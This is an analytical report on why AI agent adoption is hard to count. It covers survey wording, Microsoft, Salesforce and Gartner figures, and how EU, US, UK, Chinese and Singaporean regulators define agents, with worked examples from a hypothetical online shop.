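The U.S. Census Bureau asked a second set of extra questions from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). None of them covered AI agents separately. They covered 15 business functions, the effect of AI on employees' tasks and the use of generative AI, but the Bureau dropped the list of technologies that had included virtual agents. The closest item was whether AI performed "a task previously done by an employee". A business could tick that if it had an AI agent that processes refunds or a chatbot that answers questions staff used to handle. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how many firms have agents.

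### Official figures on agents in other countries

Statistics Canada, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Eurostat don't ask about AI agents separately either.

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) still uses wording close to the Census Bureau's old question, asking about AI used "to produce goods or deliver services". It found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI for these purposes, almost the same as the US rate. But the Canadian question covers a narrower range of uses over a longer period, 12 months rather than two weeks. Of the Canadian businesses using AI, 28.2% reported "virtual agents or chat bots", or about 5.4% of all businesses. That category is a poor measure of agent use because it includes ordinary chatbots. Statistics Canada plans new statistics on AI technologies from 2027.

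The ONS's June questionnaire (2026) lists almost the same technologies as the Atlanta Fed's survey, from autonomous vehicles to text generation with large language models. A business that used an agent could report it only under "Other" or by choosing the technology behind it. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 29% of businesses used at least one of the technologies. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the group that Eurostat surveys, the share is about 35%. The 29% figure suggests that a list of technologies is not enough on its own to produce a result as high as the Atlanta Fed's, although the two countries may differ.

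EU countries use a common set of questions. Ireland's version, the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), lists eight AI technologies, and the closest to an agent is AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. A business could tick that option for an agent, for scripted software with an AI component or for a program that only makes recommendations. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1566 de la Comisión* (2026), which sets the required data for 2027, keeps the same eight categories. Unless member states add questions, the EU's survey will not measure agents that year.

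ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium on telecommunication statistics, lists the difficulty of telling real innovations from buzzwords and of covering new developments while keeping figures comparable over time. A statistical office that added "AI agents" as a category in 2025 might have had to redefine the term a year later, which would have caused the same break in its data that the Census Bureau faced.

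The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews, held from February to May 2025, with 3,500 businesses that had at least five employees. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used "agentic AI", the least common AI technology.

- Share of all businesses surveyed: 0.16 × 0.07 ≈ 1.1%

DSIT's glossary defines agentic AI as systems that can autonomously perform tasks, make decisions and take actions, based on predefined goals, data inputs and learned experiences. The shop's tool-using agent would fit this definition. But the glossary's examples are autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, and the refund script could count as agentic AI under the second example, although it learns nothing. A business that bought a language-model agent might have reported it only as text generation,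 the most common category.

The 1.1% is also imprecise because it is probably based on fewer than 50 businesses. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business, and it acknowledges that this misses AI that employees use without approval.

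## Vendors' counts and Gartner's estimate of 130 genuine sellers

Companies that sell software for building agents can use telemetry to record some of the use that surveys miss, such as when an employee uses an agent she built for herself and told no one about. Premera Blue Cross, a US health insurer, let its employees build agents with Microsoft's tools and now has more than 900, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). An executive there would struggle to list them. Telemetry also records dates, so a vendor can apply the same test of recent use to every agent, which isn't possible when a survey relies on executives' memories.

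These records, though, cover only the vendor's own products and depend on what the vendor calls an agent. Both limits apply to the best-known count of this kind. In February 2026, Microsoft announced in *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were using active agents. The text below the headline adds that the companies built these agents with "low-code/no-code tools", which let people make software with little or no programming. A footnote limits the count to agents built with either of two Microsoft products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, and in use during the last 28 days of November 2025.

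### What the two tools can build

Agent Builder is a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The user describes the agent in ordinary language and picks the documents or sites it should draw on. In its guide to choosing between Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, Microsoft calls these "lightweight Q&A agents" and gives examples such as a bot that answers common questions about a project. Microsoft recommends Copilot Studio for agents that need to take actions in outside services.

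A manager at the online shop could use Agent Builder to make an assistant that answers employees' questions from the returns policy. It would resemble the shop's chatbot with a document attached. Microsoft calls such an assistant an agent, and its counting rule doesn't exclude it, although the assistant has no write access and acts only when someone asks it a question.

Copilot Studio can build much more capable agents that follow workflows with several steps, connect to other companies' systems and start work without a prompt, so the shop could build its refund agent there. The shop could also build a very simple agent. In an example from Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, a customer asks when a store opens. The agent uses language software to match her question to a topic called "Store hours", then follows a sequence that its author laid out in advance, with if/else conditions to work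 out which store she means.

The same product makes "agent flows", which automate repetitive tasks and can run by themselves on a schedule. The shop's refund script would fit this description. Microsoft's definitions for the 80% count don't mention flows, so it is unclear whether one that runs by itself would be counted.

All three refund systems could therefore be built with these two tools, and Microsoft did not break its figure down by what the agents could do. Most of the companies in the 80% might have agents that update records and send messages, or many might have only document assistants.

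### How one agent can count for a whole company

Microsoft counts an agent as active if a company has deployed it to production and it has had "real activity" in the past 28 days, meaning at least one engagement with a user or one autonomous run. An agent that answered one question in that period counts the same as one that answered 100,000.

Microsoft states no minimum number of agents per company, so one active agent is apparently enough to put a company in the numerator. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) states a similar minimum for a related measure, "monthly active firms", which requires one user to have intentionally used an agent once in 28 days.

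With companies as large as those in the Fortune 500, a rule like this can produce a high percentage from very little use. Imagine 500 companies with 20,000 employees each, where every employee has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using an agent in a given four weeks, independently of the others:

- Expected users per company: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2
- Chance that a company has at least one: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

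If only 0.01% of the companies' employees had used an agent, about 86% of the companies would still count as users. Real use is surely heavier, as Premera's 900 agents suggest, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how much heavier.

The telemetry behind the 80% figure also leaves out agents built on Fabric and Foundry, two other Microsoft platforms, although *Cyber Pulse*, the Microsoft report that contains the figure, mentions that customers build agents there. It does not cover agents that a company writes in its own code or buys from Salesforce, or the coding agents that its programmers use. A bank with a hundred agents on Foundry and none in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder would count as having no agents.

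Under Microsoft's loose definition, the true share of the Fortune 500 with agents must be at least as high as the published figure, because adding other platforms could only raise it. Under a stricter definition, the true share could be higher or lower, because removing document assistants would reduce the figure and adding the missing platforms would increase it. There is no public data on the size of either correction.

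The same gap affects the breakdown by industry. *Cyber Pulse* puts financial services at about 11% of "all active agents worldwide", but its footnote limits the data to agents from the two tools. The breakdown will therefore understate the share of agents in industries that prefer to write their own.

Telemetry doesn't capture agents that employees bring in from elsewhere. For those, Microsoft relied on a survey and reported that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work. However, the survey sampled 1,725 data security leaders, not ordinary employees.

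### Microsoft's other counts

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said on the company's 29 April 2026 earnings call that nearly 90% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with its low-code tools, according to *Microsoft Is All-In on Agentic AI and Vibe Coding*. Microsoft has also published counts of agents rather than companies, and these cover different sets of products.

| Date | Agents covered | What an agent needs to count | Result |
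|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Copilot Studio and Agent Builder | In production, with one engagement or autonomous run in 28 days | Over 80% of the Fortune 500 have at least one |
| March 2026 | Agent Builder, Microsoft 365 Agents Toolkit and SharePoint | One day of use or one autonomous run in 28 days | 15 times as many as a year earlier |
| July 2026 | Agents registered in Agent 365 | Registration | Nearly 40 million |

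The fifteenfold growth comes from the *Work Trend Index*. Its count includes agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but its list of tools for creating agents omits Copilot Studio, where customers build the more capable ones. *Evaluating Your Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Options* (Connell, 2026) describes SharePoint agents as the simplest of four options. A user creates one inside a document library by giving it a name and some instructions. It can then read the documents in that library, but it cannot take actions or connect to anything outside. The growth is probably real, since Microsoft applied the same rule at the start and end of the year, but an unknown part of it is growth in assistants that read documents.

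In July 2026, Microsoft described the measure again, this time as covering three types of agent, including what it calls "custom engine" agents. It said each qualifying agent counts once, however much people use it.

Microsoft's usage report for administrators uses another rule. It covers the last 7 or 30 days, and an agent is active if at least one person sent it a prompt and received a response. The report includes agents that Microsoft and its partners built, so one of Microsoft's ready-made agents would appear after a single question. If the shop had an agent that checked stock levels every night without a prompt, Microsoft's 28-day measure could include it, but the shop's own report would not show it as active.

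The 40 million figure counts registered agents, whether or not they are active. Companies use Agent 365 to register and control their agents, including those built outside Microsoft's platforms. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reports that Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies two months after its launch. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 99,000, the average is about 400 to 2,000 agents per company. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) asks how many of these agents do useful work, which registration alone doesn't show.

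### Salesforce's growth figures

Salesforce sells software for managing customers and Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Salesforce's *The Agentic Enterprise Index* reports that the average number of agents businesses created and deployed grew by 119% in the first half of 2025. Salesforce's customers often use agents for customer service, so the shop's refund agent would be fairly typical.

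The data include only businesses that had activated agents in production in every month of the period. They exclude a business that tried agents in January and gave up in April, as well as one that paused for a month or started in March. The remaining businesses found that agents worked well enough to keep, and they are also the most likely to add more.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 businesses had two agents each in January. By June, 40 had stopped using agents, and the other 60 had increased theirs by 119%.

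- Agents per business in June among the 60 that continued: 2 × 2.19 = 4.38, growth of 119%
- Agents per business in June among all 100: (60 × 4.38) ÷ 100 ≈ 2.63, growth of 31%

Both results are correct, but only the 31% describes what happened to the typical group of businesses that began the year with agents. Salesforce did not publish a drop-out rate, so readers can't make this correction with real numbers.

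The rule can also hide growth. If another 50 businesses had started in March and had two agents each by June, the total would have risen from 200 to about 363, or by 81%. The index would leave out these newcomers too. It measures how quickly committed users expanded, which is useful, but it doesn't measure the growth of agents across the economy.

Salesforce (2026) repeated the exercise for February 2025 to April 2026 and found that the average number of activated agents per organisation had nearly tripled over its fiscal year. It kept the same inclusion rule, which is harder to meet over 15 months than over six. If 5% of businesses had no agents in any given month, independently of earlier months, about 74% would qualify for the six-month index and only 46% for the longer one. Ellison discusses this problem, known as survivorship bias, in *The Agentic Enterprise*.

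The threefold figure also comes without a starting number. Salesforce says on its community site that businesses now run 13 agents on average. That is far below the hundreds per company in Microsoft's Agent 365 register. The gap could come from differences between the customers, from idle agents in Microsoft's register or from what each company lets people register, but the published figures don't show which.

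Salesforce has data that would be more useful for judging risk. It sorts agents' actions into five levels. The lowest three cover reading records, coordinating messages and summarising documents, and the fourth covers changing records in a database. This comes close to separating agents with write access from those without. But Salesforce publishes a score for each industry, based on how many levels that industry's agents actively use, rather than the share of agents at each level. The first index did rank individual actions, with looking up records the most common and creating or updating them sixth.

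The measured growth rate also depends on the unit counted. Salesforce counts "Agentic Work Units", which are discrete tasks that an agent completes. In retail, the number of units rose 18-fold between February 2025 and April 2026, while the average number of agents per organisation across all industries roughly tripled. Salesforce describes a unit as "a task reasoned through, a decision made, an action taken", so the count covers more than the times an agent changed something.

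### Databricks counts customers

Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, measures usage in its *State of AI Agents* (2026) by the number of "active, engaged customers". It applies minimum thresholds where it needs them to represent growth rates accurately. This is sensible, because without a minimum, a feature that went from three customers to thirteen would show growth of 333%.

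Use of multi-agent workflows, in which several agents share a task, grew by 327% in four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026). SiliconANGLE attributes the growth to the rapid introduction of features for coordinating agents. Use of a new feature tends to grow quickly at first because it starts near zero, so the rate is unlikely to last and is a poor measure of how common these workflows are.

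The data came from more than 20,000 customers, but SiliconANGLE notes that it can't be used to make statistical projections about enterprises as a whole. Agents need organised data, and customers of a data platform have probably gone further than most companies in organising theirs. Even so, only 19% of the organisations had deployed agents at scale.

### Gartner's 130

In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of AI agent vendors were genuine. It blamed agent washing, which it defined as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". A company that sold the shop's chatbot or refund script as an agent would be agent washing.

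The definition depends on the word "substantial", and Gartner's announcement gave no test for it. Gartner also did not name the 130 vendors, list the ones it had examined or say how many thousands there were. It referred clients to a report on choosing the right uses for agents. The share of vendors that are genuine depends heavily on the missing total, since 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but 1.4% of 9,000.

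Gartner's other statements give some idea of what it counts as an agent. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) wrote that assistants simplify tasks but depend on human input, while agents can perform complex tasks from end to end. It used the term "agentwashing" for calling assistants agents. By that standard, many of the question-answering agents in Microsoft's count would be assistants.

The wording has varied, however. IT Brew's *How to shop for software in the era of agent washing* (2025) quotes a Gartner definition that covers any product "inaccurately labeled or rebranded" as an agent, which would include new products as well as old ones. Another version, quoted in OneReach.ai's *What AI Agent Washing Looks Like and How to Navigate Past It*, requires the seller to have the aim of creating hype and driving sales. An outsider can test what a product does but can't easily test why its maker chose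 the label. (OneReach.ai sells a platform for agents and acknowledges its commercial interest in the subject.)

Gartner also did not say whether a vendor with several products counted as genuine if only one of them was a capable agent. A large software company might sell one such agent and twenty relabelled chatbots. ITPro reported the estimate as 130 genuine products, but Gartner's figure was for vendors. If each of the 130 vendors had three genuine products, there would be 390.

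Careful researchers trying to repeat Gartner's estimate would have to choose their own vendors, tests and thresholds. They could easily get 50 or 500, and neither result would show that Gartner was wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers far fewer products but publishes its inclusion criteria, so readers can dispute individual decisions.

The 130 is best read as an expert judgement that most sellers were using the label too freely. Some evidence supports it. IT Brew also quotes Philip Carter of IDC, a rival research firm, who called agent washing the biggest gap he had seen between vendors' hype and organisations' readiness to adopt a technology. Pan and colleagues' interviews with builders also found many fixed workflows being called agents. Gartner's own advice is more valuable when the market is confusing, so it would be useful to see its list of the 130 sellers, though this is no reason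 to dismiss the estimate.

Gartner's estimate, from June 2025, is also old for this market. A vendor that had only a relabelled chatbot then may sell a capable agent now. In June 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, which completes tasks with several steps. Anyone who quotes 130 as a current figure assumes that very few vendors have improved their products since the estimate.

Gartner's estimate is compatible with Microsoft's 80%, because several hundred large companies could all use Microsoft's tools however many genuine sellers there are. The two firms disagree about what qualifies as an agent. Microsoft counts a company as a user even if its only agent answers questions from a document, but Gartner would probably call that tool an assistant.

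In May 2026, Gartner (2026) repeated its warning about agent washing for one market, supply chain planning software, where it said vendors were relabelling conventional automation as agents. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx said most of the agentic features on sale helped users ask questions and get recommendations, but did not fundamentally change how companies made decisions. Gartner gave no new count of genuine vendors, but it said full autonomy would require software to generate plans, select the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most products had not reached that level, and Gartner said vendors who promised it before 2027 were overstating what was possible.

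This is a much stricter test than the one for being an agent. In the same statement, Gartner said that current AI agents could already handle high-volume, low-risk planning tasks of medium complexity. A program that reorders kettles when stock runs low but asks a manager to approve large orders could be a genuine agent, even though it would fail the test for autonomous planning.

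## How regulators define agents

Unlike Microsoft or Gartner, a regulator can make other organisations use its definition, so a legal definition of an AI agent could give everyone the same rule for counting. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, and the official descriptions from the US, the UK, Singapore and China come from research, guidance and policy documents. None of these descriptions specifies how much planning or independence makes a system an agent.

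The descriptions do differ in what they include, as three systems that the online shop might run can show:

- A document assistant answers employees' questions about the returns policy. A language model searches the shop's documents and writes a reply, but it can't change anything.
- A coding agent maintains the shop's website. It reads the code, works out what to change and asks a programmer to approve each edit.
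- An invoice workflow starts whenever a supplier's invoice arrives by email. A language model reads the supplier's name, the amount and the order number. Fixed rules compare these with the shop's records and, if they match, the software pays the supplier without anyone checking.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to "AI systems". The law firm Linklaters divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The wording closely follows a non-binding definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD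 definition also covers AI systems in general.

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets almost no minimum, so it is a weak test for agents. The Act's preamble explains it as some degree of independence from human involvement. The document assistant meets that standard because it composes its own answers, even though it does so only when someone asks a question.

The requirement to infer excludes more, including traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The shop's refund script would therefore fall outside the Act, even though it sends money by itself. The document assistant, the coding agent and the invoice workflow all use a language model, so all three are AI systems.

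Gartner complains that sellers call too many products agents, but if legal duties applied only to agents, sellers would have a reason to call them something else. The AI Act avoids this problem by covering AI systems in general and attaching most duties to particular uses.

*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a lawmaker, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that this definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The text gives his concern some support, since the Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a bank transfer is none of these. But they are only examples, and software has to decide to make a transfer before it makes one.

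The Commission takes the broader reading. In its answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models are sufficient to cover agents, which are not a separate category. The law firm ECIJA reported this position in May 2026 in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, where "AI brokers" means AI agents and "RIA" means the AI Act. The Commission's reading seems the better one, but the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

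The same answer nearly defines an agent. The Commission describes "broad agreement" that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and carry out actions that may interact with or affect that environment. Its example of an action is a function call, which is a model's request to run a tool. This requirement is easy to meet, since the document assistant may make a function call every time it searches the returns policy. The description does not mention planning or set a minimum level of autonomy.

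### When an agent must identify itself

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission says this covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while they work, for example when booking a table or negotiating a contract. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

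The Commission's list of examples includes coding agents but excludes tools that only auto-complete code and AI that retrieves information without generating or modifying content. A search box that returned the relevant page of the returns policy would therefore be excluded, but the document assistant would be covered because it writes its own replies.

The invoice workflow probably falls outside this duty because it deals only with other software. The duty would apply if the shop changed the workflow to email suppliers about mismatched invoices. Article 50 therefore applies to the two systems that people supervise but not to the one that runs unattended. This fits the article's purpose of stopping AI from deceiving people, since an automatic payment between two computers deceives nobody. But it makes the number of systems under Article 50 a poor guide to the number of agents.

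Unlike Article 50, the guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the draft in July 2026 and said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

### Descriptions that require action

US officials have used a narrower description. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked developers and researchers for evidence on the security of agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model with scaffolding, which is the surrounding software that gives the model tools. The tools must allow "a range of discretionary actions", and the system must be able to plan and act autonomously on real-world systems.

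CAISI then narrowed its request to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which is close to requiring write access. It did not want general evidence on chatbots, or on systems like the document assistant that retrieve documents but are "not orchestrated to act autonomously".

This narrow scope suits a request about security. One of CAISI's main concerns was hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model later reads. Hijacking could do the most damage where the model can delete files or send money.

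The coding agent is within scope because its edits to the website persist. Asking for approval each time doesn't exclude it, because CAISI lists human approval among the ways to control an agent.

The invoice workflow is harder to classify. Its payments are persistent changes, but the model only reads invoices and fixed rules determine what happens next, so on a strict reading the model has no range of discretionary actions. Yet an attacker could hide text in an invoice that makes the model report the wrong order number, which is the kind of risk CAISI was asking about.

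NIST's request for information closed on 9 March 2026 and imposed no duties. NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents pose new security threats and that concerns about these threats are holding back adoption.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also requires tools. In a report on agentic AI, the ICO describes it as what developers create when they connect a large language model, or another foundation model, to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. It expects such systems to display four capabilities "to some extent":

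- Perception is the ability to work with many kinds of input.
- Planning, or actions that resemble reasoning, includes splitting a task into parts and checking for errors.
- Action includes using tools, running code and dealing with people or other agents.
- Learning and memory include adapting to feedback and to users' preferences.

The phrase "to some extent" does not specify a threshold. The ICO also lists Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions and Chan and colleagues' underspecification, but sets no minimum for any of them.

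The report's exclusions are clearer. The ICO leaves out chatbots that have no external tools, although it has seen companies call them agents. It also leaves out far more limited agents that handle a specific task and can't learn and carry out new approaches. The second exclusion would probably rule out the invoice workflow and many of the fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found in production. It might also rule out the document assistant, which has a tool but does only one job.

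The ICO can be selective because its description has no legal effect. Its report explores how agents may develop over the next two to five years, and the ICO states that the report is not guidance. UK data protection law applies to personal information whether or not an agent processes it, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its system falls outside the description. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which will carry more weight than the report. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the French and Spanish data protection authorities have also published on agentic AI.

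### China's five capabilities

China has gone further than the others in defining agents as a category. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, make decisions, interact and carry out tasks with some "autonomous capabilities".

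The definition lists five capabilities but doesn't specify how much of each a system needs. It doesn't mention tools, although the guidelines support research on tool use. The coding agent probably has all five capabilities. The document assistant lacks execution, unless writing an answer counts. The invoice workflow perceives, makes limited decisions and executes, but it never interacts with anyone and may have no memory of earlier invoices. If all five capabilities are required, it might not qualify as an agent, even though it pays bills unattended.

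The guidelines aim to help the industry grow and to keep it under control. *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* ("Why set rules for 'AI that does work'?"), a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Huanqiu, explains the concern about control: agents operate computers directly and have extensive permissions, so their failures can be more serious than a wrong answer.

The guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, therefore also classify decisions. Some belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent can make others by itself. One agent's work can involve more than one kind. The shop's coding agent might read files freely and need approval to edit them, while only the programmer can decide to publish the new site. The scheme is useful for setting permissions, but it doesn't sort agents into countable groups.

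Chinese companies have also used the word "agent" more loosely. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that two of the country's main chatbot services announced they would close their agent features on 15 July 2026, the day new rules on AI services that imitate people took effect. Some users objected to losing a long-term companion, which suggests that many of these agents were used mostly for conversation. A count based on product labels would have fallen that day, even if no software that could carry out tasks had disappeared.

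### Singapore's two scales

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead describes agency as a matter of degree. Its framework for companies that deploy agents appeared on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June.

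IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Its examples of actions are searching the web and creating files. Since searching the web counts as an action, an agent doesn't need write access. The document assistant fits this description if it plans several searches before answering, but probably doesn't if it searches once and replies.

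IMDA separates two properties that the other texts tend to mix. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on which systems it can access and whether it can change or only read them. Its autonomy is how much freedom it has to decide how to reach its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA uses four levels of human involvement, condensed from Feng and colleagues' five.

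The coding agent has a fairly large action-space and little autonomy. The invoice workflow can move money. It follows a fixed procedure, which suggests very little autonomy, but nobody approves its payments, which suggests a lot. IMDA doesn't explain how to combine these two factors, so careful raters could disagree.

A company deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs this kind of detail more than it needs a dividing line. One of IMDA's case studies concerns Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review the work:

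- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and carries it out once the employee who asked has confirmed it. No engineer is involved.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, Dayos does not let the agent act.

Dayos's agent therefore has no single level of autonomy. Anyone counting agents by level would have to choose its highest level, its most common level or its level at a given moment. Counting tasks by level would be more accurate but would require a log of every task.

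Companies also invent their own scales. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts agents into five levels of "agency" that take into account permissions, data access and human oversight. Feng and colleagues' levels measure only autonomy, so adding MSD's level 3 agents to the L3 agents of a company that uses Feng and colleagues' scale would give a meaningless total.

IMDA's voluntary framework advises companies to require human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. The shop's invoice workflow would go against this advice but would not break any rule in the framework.

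### Where the texts agree and differ

The descriptions share little beyond some ability to act. In the table below, "Chinese guidelines" means the May 2026 document, and the effects column shows what a system must be able to do outside itself.

| Text | Tools | Planning | Effects | Independence | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI system | No | No | Outputs can influence an environment | Some | Yes |
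| European Commission, answer on agents | Function calls as an example | No | Actions that may affect an environment | Not stated | No |
| NIST | Yes | Yes | Persistent changes | Acts autonomously | No |
| ICO | Yes | To some extent | Takes actions, to some extent | Pursues goals autonomously | No |
| Chinese guidelines | Not stated | Decision-making | Execution | Autonomous in all five capabilities | Policy, with few direct duties |
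| IMDA | Usual component | Some | Takes actions, including searches | Some | No |

Applying these texts to the shop's three systems takes some judgement, especially where a text has no threshold. These are the most likely results:

| Text | Document assistant | Coding agent | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI system | Included | Included | Included |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Included | Included | Probably excluded |
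| NIST | Excluded | Included | Unclear |
| ICO | Probably excluded | Included | Probably excluded |
| Chinese guidelines | Probably excluded | Included | Unclear |
| IMDA | Only if it plans several steps | Included | Probably included |

Every regulator's definition covers the coding agent, even though it needs permission before each edit. Regulators evidently treat an agent that needs permission as a supervised agent. Gartner's survey question about fully autonomous agents would have excluded the coding agent.

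The disagreement over the document assistant is mostly about whether reading counts as acting. NIST requires a lasting change in another system, while IMDA counts a search as an action. The choice could greatly change a national count of agents, because employees can easily build such assistants with tools like Microsoft's Agent Builder.

Whether the invoice workflow counts as an agent depends on whether a definition requires the model to choose the steps. IMDA is the most lenient on this. One of its case studies is a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC that drafts memos on where customers' wealth came from. IMDA presents the system as agentic, even though its agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them and have no authority to make decisions. The ICO's focus on systems that adapt to new situations suggests that the invoice workflow would not count.

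This makes official definitions awkward to use for measuring risk. Of the three systems, only the invoice workflow can lose money while nobody is watching, yet its status as an agent is most often in doubt. It can already pay a fraudulent invoice, but it would fit all four descriptions of agents more clearly if its model had more freedom, for example to investigate mismatches and decide whether to pay anyway.

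### Why no official total exists

None of these texts requires companies to report how many agents they have. The AI Act does require providers to register some systems in an EU database, but the duty depends on what a system is for. It covers most "high-risk" systems in a list of sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the full list. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

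An agent that screens job applicants would have to appear in the database, and so would a simple program that ranks CVs by score. The shop's invoice workflow would not appear because paying suppliers is not on the list. The database would therefore mix agents with other software and leave out most agents used for office work.

The unit also doesn't work for counting agents in use. If a vendor sold one screening agent to 2,000 private employers, the vendor would register one system, and the employers would not have to register anything. Companies that build agents for their own staff also count as providers. Premera, a US insurer, has 900 agents built by employees. A European insurer with the same number might be the provider of all 900 but would have to register only those with a high-risk use.

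Other duties fall on the developers of the underlying models. The European Commission notes that a general-purpose model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk, which the developer must then manage. But one model can run millions of agents, so a list of such models would be almost useless for counting agents. Filings under laws that apply only to developers above a certain size would have the same problem, since a large developer would file one set of documents however many agents its customers ran.

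Regulators have sensible reasons for this. The harm from a mistake depends more on what the software does, such as rejecting job applicants or booking meetings, than on whether it counts as an agent. If every agent had to be registered, the law would also have to define where one agent ends and the next begins, a problem Arbel and colleagues consider unsolved. Registration would be a heavy burden for a company whose employees can create an agent in a few minutes.

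As a result, governments know little about how many agents are running. In its request for information, NIST asked whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how to track the volume of their traffic over time, which suggests that the US government did not already have good figures.

Singapore's IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It recommends that companies use a central system to give each agent a unique identity and track its permissions. Companies that did this could count their agents at any time and remove those they no longer needed. But nobody collects these counts, and IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well for agents that create sub-agents.

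China may be the first country to produce an official count of AI agents. Its May 2026 guidelines propose to "explore" platforms where agents would be registered with a digital identity and a declaration of what they can do. Users could also look up an agent's developer and compliance certificates. For sensitive sectors, the guidelines provide for filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as office work, they rely on companies to assess themselves and report information.

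*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported in June on China's national standard for connecting agents. The standard covers everything from registration and credentials to the use of outside services, according to *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (Darth Sahara, 2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-regulatory convention that calls for verification systems for agents and shared infrastructure to connect them. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

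A total from such a platform would count registered identities. Like Microsoft's Agent 365 figure, it could include many whose agents are no longer active. It would also depend on who had a reason to register. A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents would need the digital identity, but a company whose agent only pays invoices through its own bank might never apply.

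## The AI Agent Index's test for inclusion

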